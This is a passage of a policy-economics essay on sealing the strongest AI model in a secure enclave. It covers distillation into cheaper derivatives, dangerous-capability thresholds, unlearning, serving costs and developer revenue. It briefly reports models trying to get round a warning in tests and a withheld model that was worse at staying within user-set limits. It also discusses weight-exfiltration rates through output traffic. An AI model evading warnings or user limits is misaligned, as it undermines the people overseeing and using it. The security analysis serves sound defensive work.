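In this example, cutting the number of copies from a thousand to ten removes most of the risk, and cutting it from ten to one removes almost none. To reduce the risk further, the developer has to address the weakness the copies share, by removing the gateway, reducing the number of administrators and limiting the outgoing line. A company that kept only ten copies in an ordinary commercial data centre, with its usual staff and connections, would lose most of the benefit. A hundred copies inside one well-built enclave would be scarcely more exposed than one, since a thief who got in would need only one. Internal research can therefore use more copies without ruining the scheme's security, provided they stay in the same enclave and the outgoing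 line stays narrow.

The strongest reason for having few sites may be cost. A developer might manage eight independent layers of security, shielded rooms and two-person teams at one building, but is unlikely to at thirty, which would take more money and more specialists, who are scarce.

Keeping only one copy of the model doesn't make it safer from attacks that would work against every copy, such as a bribed key-holder, a poisoned software update, a backdoor in the chips, or a public gateway connected to the one remaining machine. The benefit is also lost if other copies remain. RAND's list of attacks includes finding additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, and training leaves many of these in saved checkpoints, test servers and backups. The developer still needs at least one spare, stored elsewhere and guarded as well as the original, because a state that failed to steal the model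 might try to destroy it. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise as rivals catch up.

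## How much of the large model's ability does a smaller derivative keep?

An enclave protects only the difference in ability between the strongest model and the one the developer sells. That difference depends partly on how the developer trains the derivative.

### Three ways to teach a smaller model

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. If *z*ₐ is the score of token *a*, its probability is

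pₐ = exp(zₐ / τ) ÷ Σ exp(z / τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The number τ is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more.

In ordinary training the model reads real text. Each step pushes up the probability of the token that actually came next and pushes down all the others. Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Their method replaces the single right answer with the teacher's probabilities for every token. The student's training then minimises a loss that Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write in this form:

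loss = −τ² × Σ pₐ(teacher) × ln pₐ(student).

The factor τ² keeps the strength of the training signal roughly constant when the temperature changes. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", and only three words could follow.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Teacher at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| engine | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

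At a temperature of 1 the student's loss is

−(0.70 × ln 0.50 + 0.25 × ln 0.20 + 0.05 × ln 0.30) ≈ 0.95.

A student that copied the teacher exactly would score 0.75, leaving a gap of 0.20 for training to close. If the real text said "cup", ordinary training would lower the probability of "mug" along with that of "engine". Distillation raises the probability of "mug" from 0.20 towards the teacher's 0.25, so the student learns more from each word than it would from the text alone.

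The second method needs only the teacher's text output. The teacher answers many questions, and the student trains on the answers as it would on any other text. Toner told the senators that developers now commonly use distillation this way to produce training data.

In the third method the student writes its own attempts and the teacher grades them. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, give the usual grade for each token as

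grade = ln p(teacher) − ln p(student).

If the student in the example wrote "engine", the grade would be ln(0.05 ÷ 0.30), or about −1.8. For "cup" it would be about +0.3. Training then makes tokens with high grades more likely. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes, which training on the teacher's finished answers would not do.

For an enclave, the methods differ most in how much data has to come out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the teacher's full probabilities take up 200 kilobytes for every token of text. Ten billion tokens would take up 2,000 terabytes, against 45 gigabytes for the text alone. To train a student on these probabilities, a developer would have to do the training inside the enclave or send out only the few most likely tokens at each step. Grades for ten billion tokens take up about 20 gigabytes, at two bytes each. But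 the student's attempts have to go into the enclave, which gives an attacker who controls the student a way to put material in front of the sealed model.

### What decides how good the student is

Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, ran the largest controlled study of the first method. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and measured how badly each model predicted text it had not seen. (This is also called a loss, and lower is better.) Their formula for the student's loss, slightly simplified, is

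L(student) = L(teacher) + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ.

*N* is the number of weights in the student and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters, apart from *g*, are constants fitted to the experiments. The second term measures how far the student falls short of imitating the teacher, and it shrinks as the student grows or trains on more text. The factor *g* rises as the teacher gets stronger relative to what the student could have learned alone. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, and past some point the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 per cent.

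In these experiments, the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. With enough text or computing, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation, though larger students needed more of either to reach that point. A developer that has no teacher and needs just one small model should therefore train it directly. An enclave developer has more reason to distill, since it has already built the teacher for its own research, but running the teacher still takes a lot of computing. For students above about 10 billion weights, the best plan for a developer with a lot of computing and no existing teacher was to divide that computing equally between training the teacher, running it and training the student. In the enclave scheme, the sealed site would supply the first two shares.

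Bao and colleagues tested the third method on mathematics problems, which are closer to what customers pay for than predicting web text. They trained five models from the same family, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, by trial and error to serve as teachers. Then they paired every teacher with every size of student, 25 pairs in all, and tested the students on 6,300 problems.

The largest student scored higher with each larger teacher, from a best score of 77.7 per cent with the smallest to 87.3 with the largest. The smallest student's score fell as its teacher grew, from 40.8 per cent with a teacher of 3 billion weights to 39.0 with one of 7 billion and 37.7 with one of 14 billion. The formula that Bao and colleagues fitted treats any teacher bigger than the student as if it were the student's size. A student with a teacher of its own size scored within half a percentage point of the same model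 trained by trial and error without a teacher.

If that holds more widely, a sealed model's great size would do little for a small student, and the developer could control its derivative's strength mainly by choosing the derivative's size. It may not, because each pair had only one training run, on one subject. Bigger teachers have helped in work on other kinds of model. *TESSERA v2 (2026)*, a project on satellite imagery, raised its student's score from 0.563 to 0.584 by doubling the teacher to a billion weights, and to 0.593 by doubling it again. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models (2026)* acknowledges that stronger teachers help at first. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in either language study, and nobody has published comparable experiments at that scale.

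Students can also lose ability unevenly. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation (2026)*, students learned to sort news headlines by type of event. Under one method, adding more of the teacher's labels made the students much worse at some categories, apparently because they had overfitted to the common ones. So a developer has to test directly whether a derivative has lost a particular dangerous ability.

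### Cheaper models against stronger ones in 2026

Developers rarely say whether a cheaper model was distilled from their larger one. The confirmed case is Google's Gemini Flash. Toner's source is Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, who described it on a podcast in February 2026. Busbridge and colleagues also list Gemini, along with Google's Gemma and Apple's models, among the families in which distillation beat ordinary training. The evidence for OpenAI is thinner. OpenAI published the safety report on its cheap GPT-6.1 Terra as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which suggests that Terra and Astra are closely related, but not that one was distilled from the other.

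Prices and scores can still show how close a cheaper model comes to the best one, whatever its origin. In autumn 2026 OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. It charged $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $5 for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised Sol as "near-Astra intelligence for a fifth of the price". The table draws on Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance*, DataNorth's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Nearly all the figures come from OpenAI.

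| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Cheaper model | Cost against Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (fixing real software bugs) | 74.1% | Sol: about equal | About a fifth |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set (operating a desktop computer) | 72.6% | Sol: 2.1 points lower | About a seventh per task |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (research tasks using code) | 68.1% | Sol: lower | $5.47 a task against $23.80 |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | Not given | Terra: about equal | A tenth per token |
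| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line problems) | 57.9% | Terra: 50.3% | A tenth per token |

Astra's lead is clearest on long technical work. OpenAI recommends Astra or Sol over Terra for the most complex coding. Astra is also somewhat better behaved. In a test of whether models try to get round a warning, Astra tried 17.4 per cent of the time and Sol 23.5 per cent.

Sol's price is a fifth of Astra's, but its size may not be, because OpenAI may have found a more efficient design or accepted a smaller profit. Sol is also the newer model, so some of the improvement may come from better training methods that OpenAI would also apply to a large model, as it had just done with GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI launched Sol shortly after cancelling the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. An advocate of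 enclaves would want Sol compared with that withheld model, but the published comparisons use the older Astra, which customers can already buy.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is cheaper than Fable 5.1, the company's expensive public model, but scored higher on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Opus scored 58 in late September 2026, and Fable had scored 53 earlier that month. Fable costs the same as Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* puts Terra at a quarter of Opus's price per token, which implies about $20 per million output tokens for Opus, or 40 per cent of Fable's price.

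Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, so this may only mean that newer models overtake older ones quickly. The index also changes. Fable led Astra by more than four points on the summer version but tied with it on the September one. A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper, either. On Terminal-Bench Science, OpenAI's figures put Opus 5.5 at $23.21 a task, almost the same as Astra, so Opus must have used far more tokens.

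### A good derivative carries the danger with it

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities in OpenAI's models: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, Help Net Security explains, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out an entire new attack from a general instruction. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI put in that category. Eight weeks later, OpenAI gave the same classification to Terra, a model it advertises for copying invoices into accounting software.

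If OpenAI had sealed Astra in an enclave and sold Terra instead, a foreign intelligence service could have stolen a Critical model from the ordinary data centres. OpenAI says that Terra keeps the protections it built for Astra. Terra may be less dangerous than Astra even though both cross the Critical threshold, but the enclave would have protected a much less distinctive model than its designers intended. Losing a model far enough below Astra to be harmless would have mattered less, but such a model would have been harder to sell.

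One comparison suggests that a derivative could satisfy most customers while lacking the abilities a state wants most. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Astra and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tied at 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, DataNorth reports that Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5. Customers who cared about the general index would have lost nothing by using the older model, while someone who stole it would have got a model noticeably worse at hacking, though still able to produce many working attacks.

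Small gaps on short tests can also turn into large ones on long projects, which helps the case for an enclave. Suppose a research project has 20 steps and all of them must succeed. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes the project with a probability of

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

while one that manages 95 per cent finishes with a probability of

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Most customers want short jobs done and would hardly notice the difference between the large model and a near-equal derivative, but a state that wanted the model for long AI research projects would. This is the best argument that a developer could sell such a derivative and still have something worth sealing. The argument weakens if the derivative can check its own work and retry failed steps. It also depends on the developer measuring performance on long projects, which few published comparisons do.

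### Can a developer leave out only the dangerous abilities?

What a model agrees to do is the easiest thing to change about it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI put a set of sensitive hacking requests to several of its models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version sold to the public, completed 1.5 per cent of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further for security work and offered only to vetted users, completed 95 per cent. The public model had most of the ability, as its ExploitBench score indicates, but mostly refused to use it. A thief can train refusals away, so the derivative has to lack the ability itself.

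One way to limit a smaller model's dangerous knowledge is to keep the relevant text out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out material bearing on biological weapons and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The models did badly on questions that stood in for weapons knowledge, and no worse than normal on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore this knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few dozen steps. Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the question, for instance through a search tool.

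Unlearning means training a finished model until it stops showing an ability, but a little retraining usually brings the ability back. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a remedy that suits the enclave scheme well. They made a teacher unlearn an ability, then trained a new student, starting from random weights, on the teacher's outputs. The student learned the teacher's behaviour but not the hidden ability. A second version partly scrambles a copy of the teacher's weights and distils into that copy. It resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. Most of these experiments used small models on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, though the second version also helped on a test of weapons-related knowledge.

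An enclave developer already plans to train a student on a teacher's outputs, so making the teacher unlearn unwanted knowledge first would add comparatively little work. But the student would have to start from random weights or from pretraining on filtered data. Students that had already learned from general text, like those of Bao and colleagues, might have the unwanted knowledge before distillation begins.

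Knowledge of biological weapons is probably the easiest to remove from a smaller model, since it is specialised and few paying customers need it. Hacking is harder to remove because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a developer that removed it would damage the coding ability that many customers pay for. AI research, the ability Aschenbrenner most wanted to keep from China, is the hardest to remove. It consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and GPT-6.1 Sol is advertised as good at all three.

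## Do serving costs already push developers towards smaller models?

If the strongest models cost too much to serve to customers, developers would keep them in-house and sell smaller ones anyway, and the enclave scheme would require little more of them than better security. That looked like a fair description of the industry in 2025, but it was harder to defend by late 2026.

### What a million tokens costs

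The cost of running a model for customers is mostly the cost of chips, so

cost per million tokens = (chips per copy × price of a chip-hour) ÷ millions of tokens written per hour.

Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour, and each copy of a large model needs 64 chips and generates 5,000 tokens a second across all its users. The copy costs $192 an hour and generates 18 million tokens in that time, or about $10.70 per million tokens. If a copy of a small model runs on 8 chips and generates 10,000 tokens a second, it costs $24 an hour and generates 36 million tokens, or about $0.67 per million. The large model costs 16 times as much per token because it uses eight times as many chips and generates tokens at half the speed.

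The number of chips needed to serve a model depends largely on memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights plus working data for every conversation in progress. Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes of weights alone would fill about 11 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which is why Raymond's estimate for a practical system starts at 12.

The speed depends on how fast the chips can read that memory, because writing each token requires reading every weight the model uses for it. Suppose a model has a terabyte of weights, all used for every token, and runs on 64 chips that each read 4 terabytes a second. Together the chips can read the weights 256 times a second, so if they served one customer at a time, they would write at most 256 tokens a second, at about $208 per million. Operators avoid this by handling requests in batches, since one reading of the weights serves the whole batch. A batch of 20 raises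 the maximum to 5,120 tokens a second and lowers the cost to about $10.40 per million. Real batches have to be larger because chips also lose time exchanging data, but each customer's answer arrives more slowly as the batch grows.

A mixture-of-experts model such as K3 escapes part of this, because using under 4 per cent of its weights for each token cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 27. The design saves no memory, and batching eats into the saving on reading, because different tokens need different experts. If each token picked its 16 experts out of 896 at random, a batch of 100 tokens would need

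1 − (1 − 16/896)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 84 per cent

of them. A very large model of this kind can be cheap to serve, but only with heavy traffic. A copy costs the same whether it is busy or not, so the 64-chip model running at a tenth of its capacity costs $107 per million tokens.

Serving costs also affect training. Developers commonly train a small model on far more text than would make the best use of the training budget, because a smaller model saves them money on every token they later serve. At a trillion tokens a day, saving $1 per million tokens comes to $1 million a day, so an extra $50 million of training pays for itself in 50 days.

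### GPT-4.5, Behemoth and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model to date, in late February 2025. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes by Glenn Lockwood. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips used to run AI models. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites this as a sign that developers might not keep access for long.

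OpenAI kept GPT-4.5 in its API, the interface through which developers build on its models, for less than five months. On 14 April it announced that it would remove the model on 14 July and recommended the new GPT-4.1 instead. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a report that Ammon News republished, that GPT-4.1 offered "similar or improved performance" in key areas at a much lower cost, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on building future models. Paying ChatGPT users could still choose GPT-4.5 until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Some developers thought GPT-4.1 was a poor substitute. One wrote in *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that it was still far behind GPT-4.5, while another admitted hesitating to use the bigger model because of its price.

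This looks like the commercial half of the enclave scheme, with a large model withdrawn and a cheaper one on sale, except that GPT-4.5 wasn't clearly OpenAI's best model. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. The scaling itself had worked. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 and found that GPT-4.5 did as well as its size predicted or better. The problem was that developers had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement.

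Meta came closer to the scheme's division of labour. In *The Llama 4 herd* (5 April 2025), it released two models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a third, Behemoth, as their teacher. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion weights and used 288 billion of them per token, against 17 billion for each of the smaller two. Maverick could run on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta distilled Maverick from Behemoth during Maverick's main training, so that it could reuse most of Behemoth's calculations instead of repeating them, and credited Behemoth with substantial gains in quality.

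Meta never released Behemoth. It had said only that the model was still training, and it gave away the weights of the other two Llama 4 models, so it was hardly trying to guard anything. Lockwood's notes on *Llama 4* say that Meta dropped Behemoth because it performed poorly, but they are thin evidence, and Meta had claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Whatever the reason, a teacher model can be useful for making smaller models even if it never becomes a product.

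In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025), Epoch AI explains why OpenAI probably used less computing for the final training run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for that of GPT-4.5. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and in post-training the developer improves it on particular tasks. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found methods for training models to reason at length, which made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that might once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million.

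OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the chips for experiments and possibly the training data, with Anthropic ahead in coding and the public already waiting for GPT-5. Epoch AI says in a note that the role of serving costs is unclear, because OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it into one that was cheap to run. But serving costs do matter indirectly, because the model writes huge numbers of practice answers during this kind of post-training, and a large model is as expensive to run for training as it is for customers.

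Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. A pretraining run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have tied up around half of them for three months, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible" when customers and researchers needed them too.

The move away from very large models in 2025 had several causes. Epoch AI expected it to be brief because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon cost as much as pretraining, and its cheap gains would then run out. It also forecast that GPT-6 would take more computing power to train than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

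### Large models on sale in 2026

OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. The best public evidence on pretraining is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released scores for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. The score, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.91, or 40 per cent. A later model, which scored about 0.76, or 47 per cent, began to produce what Pachocki called groundbreaking results in mathematics.

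The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, read OpenAI's graph as showing little change in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The scores then improved steeply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. This fits Epoch AI's forecast, but better data or methods could also have improved the scores without a larger model. OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI does concede that it tested on a small amount of text.

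Anthropic's margins after serving costs had certainly improved. It spent $1.02 billion serving customers in the first half of 2025, on revenue of $1.16 billion. A year later it spent $2.38 billion on revenue of $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an analysis of the company's prospectus for its stock-market listing. It kept 12 cents of each dollar after serving costs in the first period and 85 in the second. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, a company with margins like Anthropic's could not have offered a model that cost ten times as much to run unless customers paid nearly all the difference. By 2026 Anthropic's margins left plenty of room for higher serving costs, and it was selling its large models to the public. Hardware had improved as well. Racks that link 72 chips closely enough to run very large models efficiently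 were only starting to arrive in early 2025.

Chips were still scarce. Anthropic told investors that demand exceeded its computing capacity, and Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) concluded from the prospectus that a shortage of chips, rather than of buyers, limited the company's growth. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips and had warned that it might have to buy more computing at short notice, which usually costs more.

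In a shortage, the developer cares about how much each chip earns, so a small model can be the better choice even when the large one is very profitable. Suppose the 64-chip model from the earlier example sold for $50 per million output tokens, the price of Astra, and the 8-chip model for $5, the price of GPT-6.1 Terra.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per hour from one copy | $900 | $180 |
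| Chips per copy | 64 | 8 |
| Revenue per chip-hour | $14 | $22.50 |

Both earn far more than the $3 a chip costs. But if the developer could sell everything either model wrote, it would earn more by giving all its chips to the small one, and the large model would have to sell for $80 to match it. The speeds are invented, so these figures are not estimates of what Astra earns. They illustrate how a chip shortage could push a developer towards smaller models even if the larger ones make money. The push is limited, because demand for a cheap model eventually runs out and some customers want only the best one.

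Developers have also responded to the shortage by making large models cheaper to run. In September 2026 Anthropic said that typical workloads cost about 25 per cent less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, partly because of a lower price and partly because of greater efficiency, and that its margins had not fallen.

The shortage may not last. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, about half of it due by 2030. Observer, using an earlier, smaller total, reported that Anthropic would owe about 80 per cent whether or not customers used the capacity. If those chips arrive and stand idle, running one for an extra hour would cost the developer little more than electricity, so it would have a strong reason to sell its largest model.

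### What economics would leave undone

Left to themselves, developers will keep making smaller models and steering most customers to them, and will sometimes keep a large teacher model in-house, as Meta did. They are much less likely to hold back a large model that is clearly better than anything else on sale, because customers will pay extra for it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 when a cheaper model could do much the same work, and by then an enclave would have protected little. Commercial incentives therefore support the enclave scheme least when the gap in capability between the strongest model and its derivative is widest.

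A high price doesn't put a model in an enclave either, even if it keeps most customers away. A model that sold for $50 per million output tokens and brought in $1 billion a year, about 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its mid-2026 pace, would generate 20 trillion tokens a year, or about 630,000 a second, ignoring revenue from input. At 5,000 tokens a second per copy, the developer would need 127 copies on about 8,100 chips, and more to cover busy hours.

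It could conceivably put them all in one guarded building, but customers would still have to reach them through a public gateway, which the SL5 draft rules out. At two bytes a token, the answers would total about 110 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled all that traffic could send out a 5-terabyte model in a month and a half, compared with 250 days using the traffic of the thousand internal users considered earlier.

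The way developers buy and use chips also makes it harder to keep a model at a single site. Anthropic runs its models on four makers' chips, rented from several suppliers, and treats them as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move capacity between research and customers. Chips inside an enclave would leave that pool, and the developer could not switch them to serving customers in a busy week. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft, which often run the models they resell in their own data centres. If a developer sells an expensive model through them, its weights may end up in those data centres, even if few customers use it.

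## How much revenue does withholding the strongest model give up?

A developer that seals its strongest model gives up what customers would have paid for it, minus what they spend on the derivative instead. Anthropic provides the best public evidence on both amounts. It filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares in November. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the company as saying it earns "substantially all of our revenue" from AI. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list, so outsiders know much less about its sales.

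### Revenue in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone exceeded the 2025 total. The table uses the amended figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

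| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Change from previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | Not given | Loss of $1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | +144% | Profit of $0.97 billion |
| Third | $16.96 billion | +47% | Loss of $0.57 billion |

The operating result excludes much larger paper losses, which Anthropic recorded because its convertible notes rose in value. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing that Anthropic secured at short notice.

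AI companies also quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) gives $71 billion for the end of September and $81 billion for the end of October.

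Customers could take most of this money elsewhere quickly. Anthropic describes its business model as "pay-for-intelligence", and 83 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from consumption rather than regular subscriptions (The Irish Times, *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers*, 2026). Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months. Many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026).

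Anthropic also depends heavily on new models. Yeni Şafak, paraphrasing the filing, reports that more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. The strongest model's share could be smaller, because nearly everything Anthropic sold was recent, including mid-priced models that an enclave would leave on sale. Its best public model in April was Opus 4.6, and by late September it had also released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Some customers would presumably have stayed with an older version if Anthropic had offered nothing newer.

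The figure does give a reason not to use an older model as the derivative. A developer that sold only models at least six months old would put most of its revenue at risk. If it kept distilling new, smaller models, it would risk only the revenue that depends on selling its strongest model.

Anthropic warned investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits (quoted in Yeni Şafak). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) adds that the company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Both concern the risk of falling behind in building models, which is different from declining to sell them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its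 rivals if that plan fails. The plan requires Anthropic to have its strongest model for internal use but not to sell it, except that sales help pay for the chips.

### What customers pay for the best model

In autumn 2026, both leading developers charged several times as much for their top public model as for their mid-range ones. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* takes the Fable and Sonnet prices from Anthropic's price page. The Opus price is implied by OpenAI's comparison with Terra.

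| Model | Price per million output tokens | Share of top model's price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fable 5.1 | $50 | 100% |
| Anthropic Opus 5.5 | About $20 | 40% |
| Anthropic Sonnet 5 | $10 | 20% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | $50 | 100% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | $10 | 20% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra | $5 | 10% |

Mythos Preview probably cost more than any of them. Anthropic charged Project Glasswing members five times the price of Opus 4.6 for it. Opus models must have cost about $25 before Anthropic cut their price by 20 per cent in September. If Opus 4.6 also cost $25, Mythos Preview cost about $125. By September, Mythos 5.1 cost $50, the same as Fable 5.1. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at a lower price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The highest prices for a new class of model may therefore last only a few months.

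A developer could still earn some of that premium by selling vetted partners access to the enclave, but the outgoing line limits how much. The thousand internal users in the earlier example wrote 10 billion tokens a day. If partners bought the same amount at $125 per million, the developer would earn

10,000 × $125 = $1.25 million a day,

or about $460 million a year. The permitted traffic would double, and the time a thief needed to send out the weights would fall from 250 days to 125.

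Data from Ramp, a payments company, give the clearest picture of how much businesses spend on the strongest model. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that in its first month back on sale, Fable 5 made up 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of what they spent on its models. OpenAI's flagship at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25 per cent of tokens and 23 per cent of spending. These shares imply that businesses paid about twice as much per token for Fable as for Anthropic's other models, but about a tenth less for Sol than for OpenAI's others. Sol was therefore not really a premium product, and Ramp put its price at half of Fable's.

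More than two months after its release, Fable's share was still about 11 per cent, although business customers had previously tended to move to whichever model a developer presented as its most powerful. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested close to $1 billion in Anthropic, told the Financial Times that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier". He expected top models to become showcases that also help recruit researchers. Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model released in late July, overtook Fable in business spending, according to 赵's *AI商业模式遭冲击？*, a Chinese account of the same reporting.

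The 11 per cent could be too high or too low as a guide to demand for a developer's strongest model. Ramp's sample leans towards technology companies, so Ramp thought actual use of Fable was probably lower. But an unrestricted model might have sold better. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said that the government's data-retention rules had put customers off, and Fable refused many cybersecurity tasks.

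The derivative would have to compete with free models as well as other companies' paid ones. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. These figures imply that its customers paid, on average, at least about twice as much per token as everyone else on the platform. That average covers Anthropic's whole range, not only Fable, so a good derivative could keep much of the premium. But prices fall fast once competitors catch up. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated that the price of processing text fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst there, thought total spending would hold up even after a further 90 per cent price cut, provided usage kept growing at its current pace.

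Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, doubts that Fable's own share is the right measure. In Channel 24's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, he argues that Anthropic cares about total spending on all its models, which a top model raises by complementing the others. A company that might not otherwise have chosen Anthropic could come because Fable can handle its hardest problems, then send most of its work to Sonnet.

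### What happened in the summer of 2026

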